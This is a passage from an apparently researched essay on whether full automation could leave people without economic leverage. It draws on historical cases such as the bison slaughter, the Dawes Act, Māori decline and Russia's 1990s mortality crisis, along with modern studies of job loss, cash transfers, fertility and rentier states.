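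Sen argued that Britain and America, which had large numbers of unemployed people in 1981, could have had widespread starvation without social security. Their average wealth would not have prevented it, because the unemployed had no claim on that wealth except through benefits. Sen thought the most dangerous stage of development comes after most people have begun to live by selling their labour but before the state guarantees them an income. Full automation could bring that danger back to rich countries if they let the guarantee lapse.

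The theory also gives a reason to prefer legal rights to charity. A pension or benefit is part of a person's entitlement, and a court can enforce it. Charity may provide just as much food, but the giver can stop at any time. But legislatures can abolish legal rights, and Sen's theory does not explain why a government would keep paying people who had nothing to offer in return.

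## Population histories of groups that lost land or livelihood

Most famine survivors go back to their old work afterward, but some groups have lost their land or livelihood for good. Their loss is closer to what full automation would do to people who work for a living. If such a loss were enough to make a population collapse, it should be visible in these groups' histories.

The people who took a group's land usually also brought new diseases, fought wars against the group and forced the survivors to move. The decline in the group's population therefore can't, on its own, show how much was due to lost livelihood.

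Hunger and disease also make each other worse. Suppose an infection kills 10% of well-fed people who catch it and 30% of starving people. If 1,000 starving people catch it, 300 die. Enough food would have saved 200 of them, and preventing the infection would have saved all 300, so historians who blame hunger and those who blame disease can both be right.

The effect of losing a livelihood is easier to isolate when two groups faced similar diseases, wars and laws but only one lost what it lived on. The North American plains provide such a comparison.

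### Nations that lived on bison

Bison gave the hunting nations of the Great Plains meat, clothing, tents and tools. In 1871 tanners in England and Germany developed a way to make commercial leather from bison hides, and hunters came to the plains in large numbers. By 1883 they had nearly wiped out a population of about 8 million bison. The United States had signed treaties protecting several nations' exclusive right to hunt bison, but did not enforce them. Army commanders believed the nations would not settle on reservations while there was anything left to hunt, so some generals encouraged their troops to kill bison. The slaughter was therefore partly a military measure, though it destroyed a livelihood and did not kill people directly.

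Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2023), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, compared Indigenous nations that relied on bison with nations that never had. Some nations lived in bison country without relying on the herds. The Mandan, for example, mainly farmed.

Part of the evidence is height, which reflects how well people ate as children. Around the 1890s, a team led by the anthropologist Franz Boas measured thousands of Native Americans, some born before the slaughter and some after it. Feir and colleagues used nearly 9,000 of these records to calculate

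effect of the slaughter = change in height in bison nations − change in height in other nations

Before the slaughter of the bison, people in Indigenous nations that relied on the animals were about 2.7 cm taller than people in other Indigenous nations. Those born after the slaughter lost up to 2.9 cm relative to the other nations, which erased the advantage. The comparison removes any harm that affected both groups equally, and Feir and colleagues also adjusted for wars, land cessions, railways and white settlement. But the other nations were losing land too, so the result leaves out whatever harm dispossession did to both groups alike.

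In the 1900 census, among women who reached childbearing age after the slaughter began, the share of children who had survived was 10 percentage points lower in bison nations than elsewhere. Among mothers born after it began, the gap was 15.5 points. Mothers in bison nations did not have more children to make up for the deaths. Working-age men in bison nations were 19 points less likely to report an occupation. These comparisons are weaker than the one for height because there is no earlier census to show whether the gaps existed before the slaughter.

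Between 1945 and 2019, income per person on the reservations of bison nations remained about 25% lower than on those of the other nations. Feir and colleagues attribute this partly to people having few ways to adapt. For decades they generally needed an official's permission to leave the reservation. Officials promoted farming but sometimes resisted cattle ranching, and few banks were available to lend money for anything else. Bison nations that had been closer to a bank in 1870 later recovered more of their income.

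Government food was inadequate or missing in the early 1880s, when some communities ate their horses and old clothing. The government later provided food and other support, as Feir's interviewer at Wyoming Public Media (2023) explained, but this did not restore the nations' economic position. Between 1915 and 1920, rations still made up a larger share of income in bison nations than elsewhere.

### Hunger and tuberculosis in Saskatchewan

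Historians disagree about when the population of the plains fell. Feir and colleagues cite one estimate that European diseases killed 50–60% of the plains peoples between 1774 and 1839, and a later estimate that puts the figure closer to 20%. Some historians think the main decline came only after the bison were gone, when hunger left people vulnerable to disease.

Records from Saskatchewan, in western Canada, suggest that hunger played a large role in tuberculosis epidemics among First Nations. Ackley, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling historical tuberculosis epidemics among Canadian First Nations*, report that tuberculosis had reached these communities about a century before it became a major killer. The epidemics took off only when people lost their old way of life, went hungry and moved onto crowded reserves in the 1870s and 1880s. At their peak, death rates from tuberculosis were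 more than six times the highest recorded in Europe.

Ackley and colleagues tried to reproduce the death and census figures with four mathematical models. A standard model of tuberculosis fitted badly, because its population kept falling while the real one began to recover around 1900. The other three fitted much better. In one, hunger made new infections about twice as likely to turn quickly into disease. In the other two, some people were born more susceptible and died first. Ackley and colleagues could not tell from the data which of these three explanations was right. They prefer the explanation that people inherited different risks of falling ill after infection, partly because reserves with early, severe epidemics have less tuberculosis today. But they still consider famine the main trigger.

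Of five groups of reserves with population figures from 1884 to 1920, four shrank appreciably before 1900, and most began to recover around then. One kept shrinking throughout, though it never fell below a third of its 1884 size. If it lost more than half its people, and few of them had moved away, it would meet the earlier definition of population collapse. Of these histories, this group's comes closest to a collapse that began with a lost livelihood, but the deaths also required an infectious disease and crowded housing.

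### Dividing the reservations

American Indians who still had reservation land in 1887 lost much of it after the Dawes Act, which began to divide land that tribes held in common into individual plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, so the owner could not sell it and had trouble borrowing. Many owners sold after the trust ended. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, American Indians had lost nearly two-thirds of their 1887 land, and nearly two-thirds of American Indians had no land or could not meet their basic needs.

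Miller, Shane and Snipp (2024), in *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy*, estimated the policy's effect on child mortality. The 1910 census recorded when each household had received land, how many children each woman had borne and how many were still alive. Women of the same age and tribe could have received land at different ages, and so lived under the policy for different lengths of time. A woman who received land at 18 lost about 6 percentage points more of her children than one who received it at 35. The average loss was 37%, so this was a relative increase of about 17%. In the published version, the increase is a little more than 15%.

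This was a terrible toll, but too small to make the population shrink by itself. If each woman had six children, the increase would reduce the number who survived from about 3.8 to 3.4, still well above the roughly two needed to replace their parents. Even the 15.5-point gap in the bison nations would mean only about one more death for every six children.

A second estimate suggests much higher mortality. Miller and colleagues counted the people in the 1900 and 1910 census samples by year of birth. In tribes whose land the government divided between those dates, the number of people who had been under 45 in 1900 fell by about 35% relative to other tribes. They infer from results like this that mortality among young people rose by about a third and that life expectancy fell by about a fifth.

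Those figures are hard to reconcile. If 10 out of 100 young people would have died in the decade anyway, a one-third rise in deaths would leave 87 alive instead of 90, a difference of about 3%. A 35% shortfall would mean about 31 extra deaths. Such losses also fit poorly with the national census, which counted about 237,000 American Indians in 1900 and 266,000 in 1910, though enumerators may have included more people of mixed ancestry in 1910. Some of the missing people may have been alive but listed under another tribe or race. According to the published abstract, this analysis is secondary and requires additional assumptions, so the estimate for children is more reliable.

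Some evidence suggests that losing land caused the deaths. Officials more often let people of mixed ancestry take full title early, so they could sell sooner. The estimated effects were larger for them, but this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it supports Korinek and Stiglitz's proposal that people should hold scarce resources they cannot sell, because the plots were safest when they could not be sold.

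Miller and colleagues could not measure changes in disease or violence that accompanied the policy. They also had no good mortality data from before 1900 to rule out earlier trends, although a check using the 1900 census found little sign of any. Hacker and Haines report in *American Indian Mortality in the Late Nineteenth Century* that historians have reached little consensus on whether federal assimilation efforts contributed to later population growth.

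The 1930 census counted about 332,000 American Indians, 40% more than in 1900, although they were poor and many had lost their land. In 1932 Senator William King nevertheless warned that without immediate changes "the Indians are a doomed race".

### The Māori

The Māori population declined for more than a century before it recovered. The demographer Ian Pool estimated it at about 100,000 or less in 1769, when James Cook arrived, and at 70,000–90,000 in 1840, when Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain. The page *declining maori population* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, dates the lowest point to 1891.

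How far the population fell depends on who counts as Māori. *‘Improving’ the Māori*, a study of how officials classified people of mixed descent, reports that the 1896 census listed 39,854 people as Māori. The census also recorded 5,762 "half-castes", some of whom lived as Māori and others as Europeans. The population fell by between 35% and 56% from 1840 to 1896, depending on the estimate for 1840 and on how many of these people are included. It may therefore have met the definition of population collapse or fallen well short of it. Pool's *Māori Health, Colonization and Post-Colonization* does not include the Māori among the colonised peoples that went through a demographic collapse.

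The Māori population began to decline before the Māori lost much land. Until 1840 they held nearly all of New Zealand and outnumbered Europeans by about 40 to one, according to Te Ara. The most likely causes of the early losses are diseases to which they had no immunity and wars between tribes newly armed with muskets.

After 1840 the Māori population fell about three times as fast as before. By 1860 there were as many settlers as Māori. The colonial government fought several tribes and confiscated land, and from 1865 a special court turned customary ownership into individual titles that were easier to sell. Losing land meant losing places to grow food, and hungrier people in poorer housing were more likely to die of infections. But the settlers who took the land also brought more infections, so it is impossible to tell from the faster decline how much land loss contributed.

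From the 1890s the Māori population grew, even though Māori were still losing land. Survivors had more immunity, birth rates were high, and in the early 1900s Māori doctors such as Māui Pōmare campaigned for better sanitation and vaccination. By 1945 there were almost 100,000 Māori, roughly as many as in 1769. Land loss did not prevent this recovery, but it kept people poor and shortened their lives. Te Ara reports that poverty persisted and that Māori life expectancy was then still about 20 years lower than that of other New Zealanders.

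Many Europeans expected the Māori to disappear. The scientist Alfred Newman wrote in 1881 that their disappearance was "scarcely subject for much regret". James Carroll, a Māori politician, rejected this view in 1891 and predicted that economic self-development would stop the decline. The decline stopped, but prosperity came much later. Pool and Jackson write in Te Ara that the belief in a dying race survived until the 1930s, a generation after population growth had resumed.

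### Freed people after American slavery

About four million people were enslaved in the United States when the Civil War began in 1861. Those who escaped or gained their freedom often left with almost nothing, in a region where armies were destroying farms and spreading disease. Many ended up in crowded camps. In the book *Sick from Freedom*, the historian Jim Downs estimated that at least a quarter of the former slaves fell ill or died between 1862 and 1870, including at least 60,000 who died of smallpox. *The Price of Liberation*, a 2012 New York Times article about the book, called its figures "necessarily tentative".

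Some readers mistook the number of people who "got sick or died" for the number who died. One writer's claim that as many as a million had died was corrected in a discussion under the blog post *Sick From Freedom Makes for Strange Bedfellows* (2012). In an interview published by Bunk, a history website, Downs called the death toll "completely unknowable" at one level, because the army had no system for counting dead freed people and later records often went missing. Downs was confident only that more than a million people had received treatment.

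Census figures make a million extra deaths unlikely. Kelly Miller's *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1897) gives the Black population for each decade, which grew by 55% between 1840 and 1860 and by 48% between 1860 and 1880, from 4.44 million to 6.58 million. If the earlier pace had continued, the 1880 population would have been about 285,000 larger. That gap would include babies never born as well as deaths, and growth would probably have slowed somewhat anyway. The gap is consistent with a disaster that killed a great many people, but a million deaths would be hard to reconcile with it unless births then rose steeply.

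Freed people had lost their homes and food supply, but employers still wanted their labour, and this affected the care they received. Downs found that the government's medical service focused less on curing the sick than on picking out healthy workers and sending them back to the fields. Officials fought the 1866 cholera outbreak, which mainly affected white people, much harder than they fought smallpox among Black people. This fits the argument that being needed protects people, though racism clearly mattered as well. But the protection was limited, because people too ill to work benefited little from the demand for workers.

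The government hospitals supplied more food, clothing and shelter than medical treatment, according to a review of *Sick from Freedom* in the journal *Essays in History*. Some of the doctors took their patients' illnesses as a sign that Black Americans would die out.

Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, published the most influential version of that prediction in 1896. According to History News Network, he claimed that Black southerners had been healthy at emancipation and were now heading for "gradual extinction". In another work, he expected the Black population to grow for about thirty more years and then shrink until its "final disappearance". He blamed "race traits" rather than living conditions.

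Kelly Miller, a Black mathematician at Howard University, took the forecast apart:

- Hoffman relied on the 1890 census, in which the growth of the Black population suddenly dropped from 22% to 13.5% per decade. Such a break from a steady trend, without any obvious cause, suggested that enumerators had missed people.
- Without immigration, the white population had grown by only 13.35% in the same decade. By Hoffman's reasoning, it was in even more danger.
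- Black death rates in American cities were high, at 32.6 per thousand in Washington, but Munich's was 33.4. Before the Civil War, white death rates in New Orleans and Mobile had been above 50, and sanitation had since reduced them.

The 1900 census supported Miller. It counted 8.8 million Black Americans, about 18% more than in 1890, and by 1930 there were 11.9 million. Hoffman had treated a probable counting error as the start of a trend, and treated deaths from poverty and bad sanitation as a fixed racial characteristic.

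### English handloom weavers

The weavers' case comes closest to a loss of livelihood without war, conquest or a new disease. Around 1805 a cotton weaver in Bolton, in Lancashire, could earn about 25 shillings a week. This fell to about 9 shillings by 1820 and less than 6 by 1830, while food prices fell far less. Much of the damage came before power looms were common, because weaving plain cotton was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up. The spread of power looms then removed any chance of recovery.

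George Henry Wood, a statistician who published a history of cotton wages in 1910, estimated that the British cotton industry had about 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s. By 1850 it had about 43,000, and by 1862 only 3,000. Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* of their "gradual extinction" and claimed that many had starved.

Handloom weaving died out as an occupation, but most weavers and their families survived its decline. Lancashire's population tripled between 1801 and 1851, from about 670,000 to just over two million. Factories were hiring, though they sometimes preferred women and children to the weavers, and younger men moved into other trades or emigrated. Older weavers often stayed at their looms for decades in severe poverty, with some help from poor relief. The trade shrank because too few people entered it, much as the number of horses fell because fewer were bred, but weavers continued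 to have children, who took up other work.

Nobody recorded deaths among weavers' families separately, so their poverty could have killed many people without a noticeable effect on the county's total population. Migrants from Ireland and the English countryside also increased that total. Life expectancy in Manchester and Liverpool was below 30 around 1840, but filthy water and overcrowding killed factory workers there too.

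### What accompanied decline and recovery

| Group | What it lost | What else struck it | What happened to its numbers | What helped survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bison nations | Main source of food and trade | War, confinement, tuberculosis | Fell on most Saskatchewan reserves studied, then mostly recovered | Rations, farming |
| Tribes on divided reservations | Most of their land | Disease, forced assimilation | Grew nationally after 1900 despite more child deaths | Remaining land, relatives |
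| Māori | Most of their land | New diseases, war | Fell by 35–56% between 1840 and 1896, then recovered | Immunity, public health, high birth rates |
| Freed people | Homes and food supply | War, smallpox | Grew, after many deaths in the 1860s | Demand for their labour, some relief |
| Handloom weavers | Most of their wages | Unhealthy towns | No separate count; Lancashire grew | Factory work, migration, relief |

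Historians cannot attribute a population collapse in any of these groups to lost livelihood alone. Infectious disease caused a large share of the deaths in places where numbers fell steeply, such as Saskatchewan and New Zealand. There is no sign of a collapse among the weavers, the group least affected by disease and conquest. The evidence supports a link between lost livelihood and early death, especially for children, and the history of the bison nations shows that poverty can persist for more than a century after the original loss.

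The weavers and freed people could still sell their labour, which people might not be able to do under full automation. The bison nations are a closer parallel, because their skills were no longer useful and officials restricted their search for other work. They survived partly on rations from a government that had wanted their land and had little use for their labour. That counts against the idea that nobody feeds people who are not needed, although the rations came late and often fell short.

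High birth rates also gave these populations a margin against decline that many countries no longer have. With six births per woman, a population can lose more than 40% of its children and still grow. If a country with 1.65 births per woman lost children at that rate, fewer than one child per woman would survive, and the next generation would be less than half the size of the last. Such losses are improbable as long as people have access to modern medicine.

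The failed forecasts of extinction show why it is risky to project a few bad decades indefinitely or to treat a removable cause of death as permanent. They do not refute the argument about AI, which gives a specific reason why the loss of livelihood might be permanent. But Newman and Hoffman also believed they had found a permanent cause, and both underestimated how far people could recover once epidemics passed and sanitation improved.

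### Groups that left few records

These histories may make survival look more common than it was, because only groups that survived in some form left long series of records. Boas's team could measure only living people, so if the shortest and hungriest children had already died, the loss of height understates the harm. Census takers in 1910 could ask only surviving mothers about their children. In Saskatchewan, the smallest of the five groups of reserves may have lost people before anyone began counting.

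Such records can miss cases like the Beothuk of Newfoundland. As European fishermen and settlers occupied the coast, the Beothuk retreated inland and lost much of their access to fish, seals and seabirds. Hunger, tuberculosis and killings by settlers reduced them to a handful of people. Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died of tuberculosis in 1829, and much of what historians know about the group's final years comes from her drawings and testimony. Lost livelihood probably contributed more to the Beothuk's disappearance than to any of the declines in the table, but no census exists from which to calculate its share.

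## Effects of losing work, or receiving money, on deaths and births

Most groups that lost their livelihood in earlier centuries faced war or new diseases at the same time. Modern records make the effect of lost work easier to isolate, because researchers can compare people who lost their jobs with similar people who kept them. But very few people in these studies were short of food.

### Displaced workers in Pennsylvania

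In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter linked wage records for a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's workers to national death records up to 2006. They followed men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, and compared those who left during a mass layoff between 1980 and 1986 with the rest. One employee's health doesn't cause a steel company to decline, so a later difference in death rates is probably due to losing the job.

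In the first years after the layoff, the men's death rate was 50–100% higher than it would otherwise have been. Twenty years later, it was still 10–15% higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. The percentages are high partly because few men of that age die. Between 1987 and 1993, about 5.2 in every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 in every 1,000 of the others.

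The deaths are unlikely to be due to firms dismissing their least healthy workers first. Sullivan and von Wachter also compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who stayed, with workers at stable firms, and found a similar increase in deaths.

Much of the long-run effect may come from lost income. Displaced men's earnings stayed 15–20% lower in the long run, and in these data men who earned 10% less had a death rate about 5% higher. That would imply a 7.5–10% rise in the death rate from lost earnings, which is 50–75% of the long-run increase. Less stable earnings could account for perhaps another fifth. But this calculation relies on correlations, and something like depression could both lower a man's pay and shorten his life.

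Being out of work did not by itself appear to raise the risk of death. Among men with the same average earnings, each extra quarter without work in the 1970s was associated with a later death rate about 9% lower, although these men were on temporary layoff or sick leave and had a job to return to. Men who lost their jobs after 60 had almost no long-run increase in deaths. Sullivan and von Wachter suggest that these men could rely on company pensions, Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. They also had fewer years of pay to lose, and stopping work at that age carries little stigma. We therefore cannot tell from their case whether having a pension or having a socially accepted reason not to work mattered more.

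The sample covers only men with long, stable careers who lost their jobs in a severe recession. European studies of job loss have had mixed results. One in Sweden found extra deaths for up to four years, and one in Finland found none. Europeans usually keep their health insurance when they lose a job, and often lose less pay.

### Imports, robots and routine jobs

In 2000 the United States removed the threat of sudden tariff increases on Chinese goods, which exposed factories in some counties to much more new competition than those in others. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, found that suicide and related causes of death rose more in the exposed counties, especially among white men, who held a large share of the factory jobs. Going from fairly low to fairly high exposure was associated with a suicide rate about 4% higher. But fatal heart attacks became less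 common in exposed counties, so the loss of factory work did not raise deaths from every cause.

In the version published in 2020, Pierce and Schott focus on fatal drug overdoses, which rose among white people in exposed areas. They show that earlier trends do not explain the rise, and that more people in these areas also began to claim disability insurance. Because the comparison is between places, it can't show whether the people who died had lost their jobs.

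Industrial robots are a closer parallel to AI. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) estimated their effect on American deaths between 1993 and 2007. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths per 100,000 men aged 45–54, and four more per 100,000 women. About 540 per 100,000 American men of that age died in 2000, so eight more is an increase of about 1.5%. Robots had a smaller effect on suicide and overdose deaths among middle-aged men in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

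Robots can also take over dangerous work without putting people out of a job. Sciencenews.dk's *Automation is harmful to the mental health of its human co-workers* describes a University of Pittsburgh study in which robots reduced workplace injuries. Deaths from drugs and alcohol rose in American areas with more robots, but not in Germany, where robots had not caused disruptive job losses.

Even a generous welfare state may not remove the whole difference. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Skirbekk (2021), in *Technology-induced job loss risk, disability and all-cause mortality in Norway*, followed almost 800,000 Norwegians who were employed and aged 33–52 in 2003. Routine work is easier to automate or send abroad. By 2019, the death rate among people whose jobs were one standard deviation more routine than average was 6.7% higher for men and 5.5% higher for women, after adjustment for age, education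 and family circumstances. The gap was just as large between brothers in different kinds of job.

Lost jobs probably explain only part of that gap. For every 1,000 men, more routine work was associated with about 20 fewer still employed at the end and 2.4 more deaths. If job loss caused all the extra deaths, it would have killed about one in eight of the additional men who left work, while only one in 28 of all the men died. Routine jobs may have been unhealthy in other ways, or job insecurity may have harmed men who stayed employed.

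### The Russian mortality crisis

After communism ended in Eastern Europe, the region suffered one of the largest losses of life since the Second World War, outside war and famine. Deaths in Russia rose by 40% between 1990 and 1994. *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?* (Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues, 2021) cites a UNICEF estimate of 3.26 million excess deaths in the region during the 1990s, while *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of about 7.3 million.

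Middle-aged men had the most excess deaths, mostly from heart disease, accidents, violence and the effects of heavy drinking. Hunger was not the main cause. Infant deaths and deaths from infectious diseases fell, and Russia's richer industrial regions suffered more than its poorer ones.

Researchers disagree about what made the drinking and the deaths increase. Azarova, Irdam and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns*, studied 20 Russian towns that each depended on one large employer. In ten towns, the state had transferred at least 90% of the company's shares within two years. The other ten had similar wages, health care and death rates before the reforms, but there the state had transferred less than half of the shares in any two years. Interviewers asked residents when their parents, siblings and partners had died, which gave usable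 records for 12,086 men.

Between 1992 and 1998, after adjustment for factors such as education, smoking and drinking, the death rate among men aged 20–69 was 13% higher in the fast-privatised towns than in the slow ones (margin of error 1% to 26%). The estimate for women was similar but could be due to chance. There was no such difference between the two groups of towns from 1985 to 1991, before privatisation.

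Unemployment cannot explain the gap, since about 13% of men in both groups of towns had been out of work in the 1990s. Azarova and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been the loss of services that employers provided. Large Soviet employers had supplied housing, health care, canteens and childcare, but stopped when new owners took over. Local councils inherited these duties without enough money to perform them. If so, part of the danger came from losing services tied to a job, which wage and employment figures would not show.

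In *Privatisation and mortality in Russia*, Vlassov and Vishnevsky (2017) call this reading too simple. Healthy young families may have left the fast-privatised towns, which would raise the death rate among those who stayed. Some of the slowly privatised towns had privileged supplies of goods and kept them for longer. Vlassov and Vishnevsky also point out that many demographers think the peak in deaths consisted largely of deaths that earlier events had postponed.

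The most likely reason for such a delay is Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which ran from 1985 to 1988. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, attribute a large share of the later deaths to the end of the campaign. In their account, the campaign kept heavy drinkers alive for a few years, and many died once alcohol was easy to get again.

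In their 2021 reply, Azarova and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that the pattern depended on a group of thinly populated regions in the Far East. In the rest of Russia, where about 80% of the population lived, deaths did not later rise clearly more in regions where the campaign had mattered more. Deaths also rose among Hungarian men, although Hungary had no such campaign. This weakens the alcohol-policy explanation but does not establish that privatisation caused most of the deaths, since even a 13% difference between towns is small compared with a 40% national increase.

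Hungary is also the best evidence from this period that benefits can protect people. Scheiring and colleagues report that it lost a larger share of its industrial jobs than Russia did, and that 22% of all its jobs disappeared between 1989 and 1995. Yet male life expectancy fell by 1.5 years, compared with seven in Russia. Unemployed Hungarians received 70% of their previous earnings for the first six months and could claim benefits for up to two years, and many older workers retired early. In Russia, only 12% of unemployed people received any help in 1992, and the average benefit in 1993 was 12% of average pay. The two countries also differed in drinking habits and in how well the state functioned, so benefits may explain only part of the difference. Scheiring and colleagues warn against treating their results as causal.

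Lost status seems to have mattered as well as lost income. In both countries unemployment grew faster among women, but the death rate rose more among men. Scheiring and colleagues suggest that men suffered more because others expected them to provide for a family. Full automation might reduce this shame, since people could not be blamed for lacking jobs that no longer existed. It could also make the loss of purpose permanent. None of these studies tests which effect would be stronger.

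These increases in deaths are far too small to cause a population collapse by themselves. In the earlier example of a growing population with 8 deaths per 1,000 people a year, a 15% rise would add 1.2 deaths per 1,000. Halving that population in 80 years would take about 17 additional deaths per 1,000 a year. Russia's death rate rose from 10.4 per 1,000 in 1986 to 15.7 in 1994. But none of these studies shows what would happen to people who had no income at all.

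### Money without work

The strongest evidence that money alone can save lives comes from rural Kenya. Starting in 2014, the charity GiveDirectly gave unconditional one-time payments of $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households, in villages that researchers had chosen at random from a group of 653. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) used data they collected on over 100,000 births and found that the payments reduced deaths before age one by 48% and before age five by 45%.

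The benefit faded quickly if the money came more than three months before or after the birth. Around the time of childbirth, mothers who received the money worked 53% less, ate better and were 45% more likely to give birth in a hospital. Walker and colleagues found the fall in deaths mainly in households whose other spending had grown little, which suggests that these families spent the money on health. According to Devex's *Cutting aid could kill children. Giving cash could save them*, the effect was strongest near clinics.

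A similar payment would save far fewer infants in a rich country. Edward Miguel, a co-author of the study, told Michigan Public's *Researchers discover a secret weapon that saves babies' lives* (2025) that infant and child mortality in rural Kenya is about ten times the American level. However, if people in rich countries lost their income and access to health care, their situation would be closer to that of the Kenyan families.

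Government cash programmes have shown smaller effects. *The effects of cash transfers on adult and child mortality in low- and middle-income countries* (Richterman and colleagues, 2023) compared death rates in 37 countries before and after some of them introduced large programmes. The programmes were associated with a 20% lower risk of death for women and an 8% lower risk for children under five, but had no clear effect for men. Death rates fell more where programmes paid more and reached a larger share of the population. Governments did not start the programmes at random times, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

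The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, is a rare case of a whole community receiving lasting payments. Since the late 1990s it has divided part of its casino profits equally among its members, whether or not they work. Each member was soon receiving several thousand dollars a year. Researchers who were already following local children found that behavioural problems declined among those whose families rose out of poverty. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee et al., 2010) found that children from the poorest households had about one more year of schooling by age 21, and that their parents did not work less.

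The effect on deaths is less clear. In *Positive income shocks and accidental deaths among Cherokee Indians*, Bruckner, Brown and Margerison-Zilko (2011) found that accidental deaths were about 2.6 times as common as expected in months when the large payments arrived. They suggest that people drove more and bought more things that were bad for their health. The community is small, so the estimate is based on few deaths, and it does not show whether the payments raised or lowered deaths over the years as a whole. Smaller, more frequent payments might avoid the increase in accidental deaths.

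These cases suggest that people living on transfers would not have to die younger because they lacked jobs. Kenyan mothers worked less for a time, and more of their babies survived. But the transfers have to be large enough, and the goods and services people need have to be available. The Kenyan families could use hospitals that other people staffed, and the Cherokee payments come from a business that the tribe owns and whose customers have money to spend. Under full automation, machines could staff the hospitals, but someone would still have to decide to run them for people who brought in no profit.

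### Lost work and births

Fewer births could shrink a population much more than these increases in deaths would. In Russia, annual deaths rose from about 11 to 15 per 1,000 people between 1990 and 2000, while births fell from about 13 to 9, so the two changes contributed about equally to the country's population decline. If the gap between deaths and births in 2000 had persisted with no migration, the population would have halved in roughly a century. It fell by only about 4% between 1993 and 2010, because immigrants replaced some of the losses and births partly recovered.

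The economist Ann Huff Stevens lists lower fertility among the lasting effects of job loss, along with more divorce and worse health for displaced workers' children. Why births fall seems to depend on who loses work. In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) studied American areas where import competition destroyed manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2014. When men's earnings fell relative to women's, fewer couples married and women had fewer children. A larger share of children were born to unmarried mothers and lived in poverty.

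Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, found that in American regions with more robots, married women had fewer children and unmarried women had more, so overall fertility did not change. It is too early for similar evidence on AI. Surveys can record only people's plans, and it takes decades to see how many children a generation ends up having.

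Job loss may reduce births more by interrupting careers than by cutting income. In *Clash of Career and Family*, Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer (2012) followed Austrian women whose workplaces had closed. Over the next three to six years, they had 5–10% fewer children than similar women who kept their jobs, mainly because women in white-collar jobs had fewer. The career interruption seemed to matter more than the lost pay, since the women had to establish themselves with a new employer before having a child. If nobody had a career to rebuild, that reason for waiting would disappear, and parents would have more time. In Kenya, the cash payments temporarily raised fertility by 10%.

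Small effects on births can become large if they last. If lasting insecurity cut a total fertility rate of 1.6 by a tenth, births after three generations would be about 32% of their original number instead of 44%.

### Decline without excess deaths

At a total fertility rate of 1.0, against the 2.1 that keeps numbers constant, each generation would be just under half the size of the one before:

births after three generations = (1.0 ÷ 2.1)³ ≈ 11% of the original number

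The total population shrinks more slowly, because people born in larger generations are still alive. The table shows a simple case in which a constant population suddenly switches to a rate of 1.0. Women have their children at 30, everyone lives to 80, and nobody migrates.

| Time since the change | Annual births over the past 30 years | Population | Share aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 100% | 100% | 25% |
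| 30 years | 48% | 80% | 31% |
| 60 years | 23% | 51% | 49% |
| 90 years | 11% | 24% | 49% |

The population falls to half its original size after about 61 years, even though nobody dies early. This meets the definition of population collapse. In this example, any rate that stayed below about 1.5 would halve the population within 90 years.

Many rich countries are already below that level, and loss of economic leverage is not the reason. South Korea's total fertility rate was 0.72 in 2023, when employers still needed workers and fewer than 3% of the country's workers were unemployed. Long working hours and the cost of housing and education may all discourage South Koreans from having children. If a population like this kept shrinking after full automation, that would not be evidence that anyone had stopped providing for it.

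Whether such a decline counted as neglect would depend on how many children people would have if they were secure. A couple who want two children but can't afford enough food or space for the second have been neglected if a government or the owners of the machines could easily provide it, while a couple who want only one child and have one have not. Suppose women average 1.0 children each but would average 1.4 if their incomes were secure. After three generations, births would be at 11% of their original level instead of 30%. Most of the decline would have happened even with secure incomes, though deprivation would have made it much worse.

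The difference would be hard to measure, because people adjust the number of children they want to what they think they can afford. If births fell among people who had just lost their income, with no similar fall among those who still had one, that would be a reason to suspect deprivation. Neglect could also come later, because half of the population in the table is eventually over 60, and many of these people would have no children to look after them if nobody else paid for their care.

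## Governments that do not need their citizens' taxes

Oil states are the closest any countries have come to having governments that can do without their citizens' work. Oil production needs few workers, and most of the profit goes to the state. Some of these states badly neglect their citizens, but others provide free health care and guaranteed government jobs and charge no income tax. The generous ones are evidence against the idea that governments look after people mainly because they need them.

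### Why untaxed citizens might lose influence

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added two conditions. The money must go directly to the state, and only a few people can be involved in earning it, while everyone else helps distribute or spend it. Wheat exports would not create a rentier state, because farming employs many people and the money goes to them.

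Historians have argued that people in early modern England and France demanded representation when their kings tried to tax them. A government with enough oil money can leave people untaxed, so they have less reason to demand it. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, gives the example of Kuwait and Qatar, whose rulers became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil. Ross also cites a sceptic, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

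Low taxes are one part of what Ross calls the rentier effect. Governments can also use oil money to buy support, and to keep businesses and associations so dependent on the state that nobody can organise against it. Ross also describes a repression effect, in which governments spend the money on soldiers and secret police.

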